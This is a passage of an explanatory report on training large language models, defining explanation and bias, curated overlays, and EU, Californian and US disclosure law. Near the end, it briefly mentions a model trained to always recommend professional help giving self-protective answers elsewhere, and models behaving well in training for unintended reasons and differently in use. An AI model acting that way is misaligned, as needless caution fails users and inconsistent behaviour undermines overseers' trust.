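# Explaining generative models trained on very large unstructured datasets, and whether curated overlays can control their bias

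## How generative models are trained, and what "explanation" and "overlay" mean here

A generative model is a computer system that produces new text, images or sound after training on a large collection of existing examples. The most widely used are large language models, which generate text and power assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers first train such a model on a very large body of text that nobody has read in full, most of it from the public web. They then steer the model with much smaller amounts of chosen material, such as example answers, standing instructions and reference documents. Regulators, users and people affected by automated decisions want to know how these systems behave and why, and whether the chosen material keeps the prejudices of the web out of the output, but the way the models are trained makes both questions hard to answer.

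### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Its vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The bank refused her loan because", for example, a model might give "she" a fairly high probability, "of" a lower one, and "giraffe" almost none. Software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this process hundreds of times for a long answer.

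The model computes these probabilities using its parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers set during training. The training software gives the model the start of a passage and compares its prediction for the next token with the token the writer used. The penalty for a poor prediction, called the cross-entropy loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. The penalty is about 2.5 for a probability of 8%, about 0.7 for 50%, and zero for 100%. An algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and moves on to the next passage.

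Nobody has to label the training text, because what people wrote counts as the right answer, so developers can train on trillions of tokens. If people writing on the web blamed careless spending for women's refused loans more often than for men's, a model that reproduced the difference would score better in training than one that did not.

### From base model to assistant

Engineers call this first stage pretraining, the text it uses the pretraining corpus, and the resulting model a base model. A base model continues text and does little else. If it is given the question "Why did the bank refuse her loan?", it may well produce more questions, such as "Can she appeal?", because web pages often list questions together. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, gives a similar example in an explainer on generative AI, where "What is Mozilla?" may produce "What is Firefox?"

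Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, chosen dataset, typically prompts paired with good answers. For example, someone might pair the loan question with a reply that lists the usual grounds for refusal and suggests asking the lender for its reasons. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now on answers worth imitating, so it becomes more likely to produce similar replies.

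The next stage, preference training, uses comparisons between replies. One reply to the loan question guesses that she had overspent; another points out that only the lender knows its reasons. A rater marks the second as better, and training raises the probability of answers like it. Classically, developers train a separate reward model to predict the ratings, then adjust the language model to produce replies it rates highly. A newer method, Direct Preference Optimization, adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

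The company running the service adds system instructions last, placing them before every user's message. A bank might instruct the assistant not to speculate about individual applications. These instructions don't change the model's parameters, but they do change the text it continues, so it may answer the loan question with a short referral to the lending team.

The training stages differ enormously in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and code are public. Pretraining used 5.93 trillion tokens. For the assistant version, fine-tuning used 2,152,112 prompts and preference training used 259,922. Work on the base model took over 90% of the computing. The same order of stages is still in use. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on an open model trained with AMD's chips, lists pretraining, two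 intermediate stages, fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

Developers sometimes build "preference" data without anyone judging which answer is better. For part of the Olmo 3 preference data, the team took the "better" answer from a large model and the "worse" one from a much smaller model of the same family, using model size as a proxy for answer quality. Anyone asking whose values such training instils should know which kind of comparison the developer used.

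### What "unstructured" means

The pretraining corpus is unstructured. A web page enters it as text, without a schema (a fixed list of fields that identify each piece of information) or a label marking it as true, satirical or abusive. The only record of why the page was included is that a crawler found it and it passed a filter.

A bank's table of past loan applications, by contrast, is structured. Each row is an applicant, and each column has a name, such as income, existing debt, postcode or outcome. An auditor can ask where a column came from, count refusals among women and men, correct a wrong entry, or drop the postcode and retrain the model. The table can still be unfair. A postcode can stand in for ethnicity, for instance, and removing one column may leave the same information in another, but the auditor knows where to look. A text corpus has no column for sex or ethnicity. An association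 between women and careless spending would be scattered across many sentences, most of them harmless when read on their own, so an auditor could not remove it by dropping a column.

Developers do add some order afterwards. Ettinger and colleagues used automatic classifiers to sort web documents into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, for 480 bins in total. A team can then take more science and less spam. But the labels are a program's estimate of what a page resembles, and a page in a high-quality finance bin may still demean somebody.

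### Four things people mean by an explanation

Suppose a bank uses a language model to sort loan applications, and the model marks one woman's application for refusal. People who call for "explainability" may want any of four things.

A data explanation is an account of what a model was trained on, or of which training examples led to a particular output. The second kind is much harder to give. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) recommends both keeping records of where training data came from and supporting the attribution of a model's decisions to subsets of that data. It is part of a voluntary framework from the US standards agency, now under revision.

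People who ask for an explanation may want to know how the developer built the model, including who selected the data, which stages of training followed, what tests the model passed, and who is accountable for it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, calls this a process-based explanation. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes process-based explanations, which show good governance in design and use, from outcome-based ones, which concern a specific decision. A company can give a process-based explanation from its files without understanding anything that happens inside the model.

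Researchers more often want a mechanism explanation, which is an account of the internal steps by which the model turned the words of the application into the word "refuse".

The woman herself probably wants to know why she was refused, in terms she can use, rather than any of these. The ICO says such a "rationale explanation" should let people challenge a decision they think is mistaken and change something to get a better result next time. "Your existing debts exceed half your income" would help her do both. She could do neither with a list of training sources, or with a perfect diagram of the computation unless somebody translated it. The wider guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, has been under review since a new data law took effect in June 2025, but the distinction does not depend on any one statute.

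These demands are easy to confuse because people use the terms for them differently. NIST uses "explainability" for the mechanisms underlying a system's operation and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, report a traditional usage that is close to the reverse, in which interpretability is how far a person can understand the inner workings directly and explainability is the use of secondary methods to account for an output. Two people can therefore agree that a model must be "interpretable" and want different things, so it is safer to specify what is wanted.

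If asked why it refused the loan, the model will generate a fluent reason, but that reason is more predicted text and may have little to do with what drove the decision. An explanation is faithful, rather than merely plausible, if it names the real causes of an output. Atakishiyev and colleagues caution that it remains unclear whether explanations are faithful, even when models write out their reasoning step by step.

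### What counts as bias

In this report, bias means a difference in how a model portrays or treats social groups that unfairly disadvantages some of them. NIST divides AI bias into systemic, statistical and human-cognitive kinds, and notes that each can arise without prejudice or discriminatory intent.

Explicit bias appears in a model's answers to direct questions about a group. For example, an explicitly biased model generates "yes" when asked whether women are worse with money. Covert bias appears only in choices and associations, and the same model may reject the stereotype when asked about it directly. Psychologists and much of the technical literature call covert bias "implicit". The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) finds it in word associations, generated text and decisions.

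Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a number. They adapted a test that psychologists use on people. The prompt gives two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, half to do with weddings and half with offices, and the model must put one of the names beside each word. The score is

bias = (share of Julia's words that are wedding words) + (share of Ben's words that are office words) − 1

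If every wedding word goes to Julia and every office word to Ben, the score is 1. Shares of 3/7 and 6/7 give 0.29, an even split gives 0, and a complete reversal gives −1. A model that declines to endorse stereotypes will still do the task because no single pairing is objectionable. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, correctly answered "not enough info" on 98% of the ambiguous questions in a standard bias test. But in the team's own decision tasks, it tended to recommend candidates with Caucasian names for supervisor posts and candidates with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical ones.

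A second distinction is between representational and allocational harm. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines representational harm as referring to someone in a negative, stereotypical, denigrating or unfair way because of their identity. Allocational harm is the inequitable distribution of resources, opportunities or services, such as loans or jobs. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) attributes the distinction to 2017 work by Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach. An assistant that answers the loan question with a remark about women and shopping causes representational harm, while a sorting system that refuses women more often than men with the same finances causes allocational harm, even if its wording is courteous.

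Sources differ on how representational and allocational bias are connected. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls allocational bias a direct consequence of representational bias, while the 2022 paper says only that portrayal is often upstream of allocation. The weaker claim is better, because a model can disadvantage people in one postcode without portraying them in a demeaning way. Both works also list unequal quality of service or performance as a harm, as when an assistant answers well in standard English and badly in another dialect. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) reports no consensus on a full taxonomy of harms, and adds that researchers studying generative systems often fold poor service, stereotyping and denigration into representational harm. To interpret a claim that a method "reduces bias", readers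 therefore need to know which bias the researchers measured and how.

### What an overlay is

An overlay is any structured layer that someone adds to a model trained on unstructured data in order to steer it. This is not a standard technical term, and engineers usually refer separately to fine-tuning, retrieval, system prompts and guardrails. A common name is useful because these layers are all meant to give people who cannot inspect or correct the corpus a layer that they can inspect and correct.

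| Kind of overlay | What the developer adds | For the loan question | Changes the parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated fine-tuning data | Chosen example answers, or comparisons between answers | Model replies that list the usual grounds for refusal | Yes |
| Retrieval source | A collection of documents that software searches for each question | The bank's current lending criteria | No |
| Instructions | Standing text ahead of the user's message | "Do not speculate about individual applications" | No |
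| Filters | A separate check on the prompt or the answer | A block on replies that insult the applicant | No |

*Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) describes how retrieval usually works. A controlling program runs a search, then rewrites the prompt to include the content it found and an instruction to answer from that content. The model still generates its answer token by token, but the text it continues now includes the retrieved passage.

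The Olmo 3 fine-tuning set is structured only in comparison with the web pages used in pretraining. Probably no one person has read all 2.15 million of its prompts, but each belongs to a named collection with a stated purpose, so an outsider can work out that about 110,000 of them, or 5%, are there for safety. No one can make a similar count for the web pages.

The boundary between layer and base is also blurred. When training Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues added a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens between pretraining and fine-tuning. About 6 billion of those tokens were instruction data of the kind once reserved for fine-tuning, so the base model has already had some steering before anyone fine-tunes it. Mozilla points out that this makes it hard to assign blame, especially when one company supplies the base model and another adapts it. If the finished chatbot makes racist remarks,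 it is unclear which company is responsible.

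## What the law requires developers to explain

When one company trains a model and another builds a service on it, legislators have to decide which of them must explain what, and to whom. The EU AI Act, the most extensive law on the subject, distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or model and put it on the market, from deployers, which use it. In the loan example, the bank is a deployer. Some of the Act's duties apply to "general-purpose AI models", such as large language models, which can serve many different tasks. Others apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for scoring people's creditworthiness. The EU's older data protection law, the GDPR, gives rights to the people whose data an organisation processes. California's AB 2013 covers only training data.

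| Law | Who must explain | To whom | What | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Provider of a general-purpose model | The public | Summary of the training content | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Provider of a high-risk system | Authorities, through technical documentation | Quality of the data and checks for bias | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring |
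| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployers | How to interpret and use the output | 2 December 2027 for the same uses |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer of a high-risk system | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 in practice |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Organisation responsible for the personal data | The person affected | The logic of an automated decision | 25 May 2018 |
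| California AB 2013 | Developer of a public generative AI system | The public | Twelve facts about the training data | 1 January 2026 |

In July 2026, the EU postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk rules through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for uses in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, education and credit, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. Legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard, on quality management, and the rest as still under development.

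### Public summaries in the EU

Article 53(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The European Commission's AI Office issued a template for this summary in July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes it as a six-page form in three sections. Providers identify themselves and the model, list their data sources (public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data, synthetic data and other data), and explain how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. For scraped material, they list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken, with a lighter rule for small companies. A reader could learn that a newspaper or forum was a large source, but not which of its pages the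 developer kept.

The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright and data protection. The Act's preamble says the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. Someone investigating how a model portrays women or migrants can use it to see where the training data came from, but not to examine the data itself.

Blankvoort and colleagues searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the template appeared. The team assessed the five summaries against 242 metrics for qualities such as clarity, completeness and ease of access. Of these metrics, 46 concerned scraped data and 14 concerned user data. An assessor without access to the corpus can judge a summary's clarity much better than its accuracy.

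The January count covers a period when the Commission could not yet fine developers. New models already needed a summary on release, but the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Fines can now reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The count therefore shows how little the duty achieved without penalties, and one taken after August 2026 would be a fairer test of the law.

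### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets online. The statute lists twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a general range
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material
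6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose
10. the period over which the data were collected
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The law covers systems released as far back as 2022 and exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. None of the twelve topics covers which social groups the data describe or how they are described, so a developer could address all twelve fully and disclose almost nothing about bias.

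Early disclosures have been incomplete, and Orr (2026) calls them broad and vague at best in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. OpenAI's disclosure lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, a description that would fit almost any large language model. Copyright holders cannot tell from it whether their work is included. Anthropic was also working to comply, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law.

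Enforcement is weaker than in the EU. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it and sets no standard format for disclosures. The state's attorney general would probably have to sue under California's general unfair competition law, which caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue too, but they must show that they lost money because of the failure to disclose, so a novelist whose books are in the corpus would find it easier to sue for copyright infringement.

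Japan introduced a non-binding code in August 2026. In the United States, Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Vendors can show neutrality by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and the order discourages agencies from demanding model weights (the parameters). The order uses "bias" mainly to mean political slant, and its leading example is diversity, equity and inclusion. A vendor could therefore comply without testing whether its model refuses loans to women more often than to men with the same finances.

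### Data quality in high-risk systems

Article 10 of the AI Act comes closest to regulating bias in training data directly. Datasets for high-risk systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also examine them for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

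A provider could do this for the bank's table of past loans by comparing the share of women in the table with the share among applicants and looking for missing groups. If the system runs on a general-purpose language model, the data include a pretraining corpus that another company assembled and keeps secret. A vendor that fine-tunes the model on 20,000 loan files can document those files thoroughly and still know almost nothing about the trillions of tokens in the pretraining corpus.

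The 2026 amendments partly address this. Under the revised Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be used for high-risk purposes, as many providers may do. These provisions also do not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027, and "necessary" information could mean only test results and a data summary, without access to the corpus.

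Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must also include relevant information about the training data where appropriate. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that providers meet part of this duty with standard cards that communicate explanations of individual outputs. Such a card could help a loan officer judge how much to rely on a system's recommendation to refuse a loan.

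A change already in force makes it easier to test models for bias. To find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a tester usually needs to know people's ethnicity, which the GDPR protects as a special category of data. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data for bias checks in exceptional cases. A new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models, including general-purpose models. Testers may use the sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and they must delete it once the bias has been corrected. Article 4a does not require this wider group to carry out bias checks.

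### The refused applicant's right to an explanation

The woman whose loan application failed already has the right, under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about her, and about its consequences. The right is tied to Article 22, which covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice rejected the argument that a credit agency only supplies a score and the lender makes the decision. Producing the score now counts as an automated decision if the lender's choice depends decisively on it, according to Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry.

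In February 2025, the court explained what "meaningful" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty, because an ordinary person could not follow it. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

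A lender with a conventional scorecard can do all of this. It knows, for example, that the scorecard deducts 40 points for a missed payment and that 20 more points would have secured the loan. If the lender uses a language model instead, it cannot state the principles "actually applied", because nobody wrote them down and the explanation the model generates may not reflect how the decision was produced.

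The lender can, however, test what would have changed the result, for example by using software to resubmit the application with the debts halved. Because the model's choice of tokens is partly random, one rerun would prove little, so the lender would need to run each version many times. If the model recommended refusal in 90 of 100 runs with the real debts and in 15 of 100 with half the debts, the lender could truthfully tell the applicant that lower debts would probably have changed the result. Running the same test with a man's name might reveal sex bias, which the lender may not want to report. The method works less well on free text, such as a covering letter, which has no separate fields to change. A tester could alter the letter in thousands of ways without finding the phrase that affected the result.

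The court's suggestion about different data therefore probably also applies to language models, but its demand for the principles actually applied is much harder to meet. The judgment concerned a credit score and did not discuss language models, so a future court could set different requirements for them. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that methods for generating explanations are inadequate for credit scoring and that lawyers should read the word "explanation" broadly, an approach it calls "justifiable AI". On a broad reading, a bank might defend a refusal on grounds that are sufficient on their own, such as the applicant's debts. That would help the applicant contest the decision, but the justification need not reflect what the model did.

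Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people adversely affected by a decision the right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers all Annex III systems except those for critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It goes further than the GDPR because it applies even when a human made the final decision. The preamble refers to decisions based predominantly on the system's output, which Wendehorst and Dorffner interpret as any use that could substantially influence the result. They also argue that a bank cannot avoid the obligation by claiming that it gave a high-risk system only a minor role.

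This right, set out in Article 86, has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but there is probably no system for it to apply to until 2 December 2027. The 2026 amendments postpone Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that duties the amendments do not address keep their original dates. But Article 86 covers only decisions based on a high-risk system, and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise concludes that the right's practical reach depends on the high-risk timetable.

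An applicant's lawyer could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, and that credit scoring is on the list today. Wendehorst and Dorffner's analysis counts against this argument, although they wrote before the postponement. They point out that the article still requires the system to be high-risk, so the right does not cover an Annex III system that its provider has validly taken out of the high-risk category.

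For some people the wait could be much longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if the systems later undergo significant changes in design. Read literally, this means a bank using a scoring system launched in November 2027 and never redesigned would still owe no explanation under Article 86 in 2031. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not redesigned. The gap may be narrower for products built on language models, since vendors often replace the underlying model, which would probably count as a significant change. Until the Act applies, refused applicants will mostly have to rely on the GDPR.

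### Matching disclosures to aims

A law can require disclosure without requiring the information that would serve its purpose. Shen and colleagues call this a specification gap. They sorted possible disclosures into levels, from written descriptions of a dataset, through "membership" queries that check whether a given document is in the data, to a sample of the data or all of it. They then matched each aim of transparency policy to the least disclosure that would achieve it. The table below gives the main results.

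| Aim | Least disclosure that would serve it | Do laws require it to be public? |
|---|---|---|
| Know whether the data include personal information | Description of the data and how they were collected | Yes, in California |
| Find out whether one's own name is in the data | Membership query | No |
| See what the developer did to improve quality | Description of collection and processing | Yes, in outline |
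| Judge whether the data are representative | Large random sample, or the full dataset | No |
| Check whether a copyrighted work is in the data | Membership query | No |
| Check that the developer licensed its data | Licence information | In part, in California |
| Check whether test questions were in the training data | Membership query | No |
| Check that people who labelled data received fair pay | Details of the workers and their pay | No |

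Judging whether a dataset is representative takes more than a description, because representativeness depends on proportions. "Publicly available web pages" could describe a corpus in which 2% of documents come from African websites, or 0.02%, and someone has to count them to find out. For common features, counting a random sample is enough. If 2% of a sample of 10,000 documents have some property, the true share is very likely between 1.7% and 2.3%, however large the corpus. But if only one document in 100,000 discusses women and credit, a sample of that size would probably contain none, and a researcher would need to search the full corpus. The sample must also be random, because a developer that picked the documents itself could choose ones that produce the proportions it wants.

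No law gives the public or independent researchers this access to the training data of commercial models, but Article 74(12) of the EU's AI Act entitles market surveillance authorities to full access to the datasets that providers used to develop high-risk systems, where the authorities need it for their work. That should be enough to examine the data behind a loan system trained on a table of loan records, but it may not be if the system is built on a language model, since the provider may never have held the pretraining corpus. Access to the data would also not establish whether the model is biased. Shen and colleagues note that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

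American food labels inspired many proposals for "nutrition facts" about datasets. In 1994 the US food regulator sampled products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped verifying labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in juice, but outsiders have no comparable test for most claims about a training corpus, because a model can learn from a document without ever reproducing it. This is a good reason to give an agency inspection powers before requiring developers to disclose more.

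### Reasons and trade secrets

Orr also objects that lists of contents leave out why a developer chose its data. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own web crawlers, and outsiders don't know how these crawlers find pages or prioritise them. Research on crawling suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. A summary that lists "web pages" would be accurate but would leave out the choices that shaped the collection. Orr adds that documentation tends to make a messy process look orderly in hindsight, so readers cannot see that the developer could have chosen differently.

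The objection applies more to current disclosures than to the statutes. AB 2013 requires developers to explain how datasets further the system's purpose and why they cleaned them. But a high-level summary can meet both requirements with a phrase such as "to improve quality", without saying whose idea of quality the filter applied. Article 10 of the AI Act goes further and requires providers of high-risk systems to address their design choices and assumptions about the data. However, those reasons will go into files for regulators that applicants and researchers will not see.

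Developers reply that they most need to protect their choices about training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company says the law violates the Fifth Amendment by taking its trade secrets without compensation, and the First by compelling it to speak. CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming ownership of personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from other people.

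In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge did not rule the law constitutional. In July, California told the Ninth Circuit that AB 2013 regulates only commercial speech, because it requires developers to disclose facts that help consumers choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The appeal was still pending in late October, and CAIDP expected an opinion before the end of the year.

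The trade-secret argument is much stronger for which sources proved worth paying for, and how a team filtered and mixed them, than for whether the data include personal information. The choice of sources and methods is expensive to work out and easy for competitors to copy, but neither is true of the fact that a dataset includes personal information. Developers also have a reason to stay silent that has nothing to do with competitors. Shen and colleagues observe that a candid disclosure can invite copyright and privacy suits that would cost far more than the penalty for disclosing too little.

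European law offers a way to check companies' claims while protecting their secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the court ruled that a company invoking trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The European Parliament and Council have also empowered the AI Office to order access to, and explanations of, the AI systems it supervises, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Confidential inspection would keep a data recipe from rivals, but everyone else would have to rely on the inspectors, who would need the staff and technical skill to examine a corpus of trillions of tokens.

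## Four views on how to make such models accountable

Inspectors with full access to a developer's files would still have to decide what counts as a satisfactory account of the model, and researchers, companies and lawyers disagree about this. Some want developers to know their training data, some want them to steer the model with a small curated layer, some want to see how the model works inside, and some would accept thorough testing of what it does. A bank that wanted a language model to sort loan applications would ask its vendor for something different under each view.

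### Know the data

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case for knowing what is in the training data. The title refers to the paper's description of a language model as a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Bender and her colleagues worry that text produced this way can circulate without anyone being accountable for it, and they see documenting the training data as a way to make accountability possible.

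They first argue that a bigger corpus is not necessarily more diverse. Internet users are disproportionately young and from developed countries, and harassment makes popular sites less welcoming to some of them. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filters then narrow the collection further. The makers of one large web corpus discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, and so probably lost many pages by and for gay and transgender people. If every stage favours the same groups, collecting ten times as many pages in the same way will leave the slant much the same.

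A model trained on this text picks up its associations, and Bender and colleagues argue that testing cannot find them all. Automatic toxicity scorers are unreliable, and some rate a sentence as more toxic because it mentions a marginalised group. Auditors also have to know in advance which groups to check. Most start from categories in US law, such as race and gender, so they might never test for caste prejudice.

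Somebody therefore needs to understand the data. Bender and colleagues warn of "documentation debt", which builds up when developers don't document a dataset as they collect it and it becomes too large to document later. They recommend that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as they can thoroughly document within that budget. The records should include the developer's reasons for choosing the data and the people whom the model's errors might harm. California's high-level summaries provide much less than this.

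The rule's strictness depends on what counts as thorough. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 150,000 years to get through Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens. The rule excludes practically every large model on the market if people have to read the text, but Olmo 3's public corpus might pass if samples and automatic labels are enough.

Following the rule could also mean giving up some benefits of large models, such as better automatic captions for deaf people. Bender and colleagues reply that larger models are not the only way to get these benefits. This was easier to argue in 2021, before developers used far larger corpora to build far more capable models. Following the rule would mean giving up more today.

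In *Fragile Foundations*, written for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, Washington (2025) makes a similar case to charities and public services. A corpus may contain more text about an old law than about its replacement, so someone who asks a model about unemployment policy may get outdated rules. Washington recommends that developers structure and document their collections as libraries do.

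### Steer with a curated layer

Supporters of overlays also start from the enormous range of text in the corpus, but see it as an advantage. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, argue that no single standard of good behaviour suits every society or every use. Developers cannot train a large model from scratch for each one, and would struggle to find enough text that consistently reflects the behaviour they want. But a very broad corpus already includes text that supports nearly any position, so a developer may only need to show the model which kind to imitate. Solaiman and Dennison, working at OpenAI, fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80 question-and-answer pairs and found that its answers moved towards the values they had chosen. Outsiders can also check a dataset this small, since anyone could read 80 short answers in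 an afternoon and object to a particular sentence.

Solaiman and Dennison concede that if fine-tuning works by drawing on suitable text already in the corpus, it may work less well for cultures with little text there. Bender and colleagues would recognise this weakness. Somebody also has to choose the values. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), lists as open questions who should have a say and who is accountable when an answer conflicts with a user's own values.

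OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave. These documents shape an overlay when the developer uses them to write or rate training examples. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that even very capable models need a written specification, because intelligence alone does not settle how to trade off one value against another. Publishing the specification lets people dispute those choices and lets users check whether the company intended a strange answer. Anthropic gives a similar reason for publishing the "constitution" for its Claude models. It also uses the constitution to generate training conversations and rank possible answers.

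The OpenAI document sets some hard rules that neither users nor businesses can override, and a larger number of defaults that they can. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, generally prefer judgement to rules. They accept that rules make a model more predictable and violations easier to spot, but say that rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. They also think that narrow training can have broad effects. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the user, may start to give self-protective answers on other subjects. Relying on judgement makes a model less accountable, however. An auditor could easily check a bank's assistant against the instruction "Do not speculate about individual applications", but would find it much harder to check whether the assistant showed good judgement.

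Both companies say that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. OpenAI explains that no training covers every situation, and that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. The public can learn from a specification what the developer intended, but the woman whose loan application failed could not learn from it why the model marked her application for refusal.

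### Open the model

Some people want to see how a model reaches its results, and they propose two ways to do it. A bank could use a model simple enough for people to follow, or researchers could learn to interpret large models after training.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, recommends simple models wherever a decision could seriously affect someone's life. Rudin wants developers to build models that people can follow, instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards.

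One of Rudin's examples is a model with only three rules, which an algorithm derived from data on people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if they are:

1. male and aged 18 to 20
2. aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
3. of any age with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that its error rates on the Florida data are similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 factors that US courts use for the same purpose. Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

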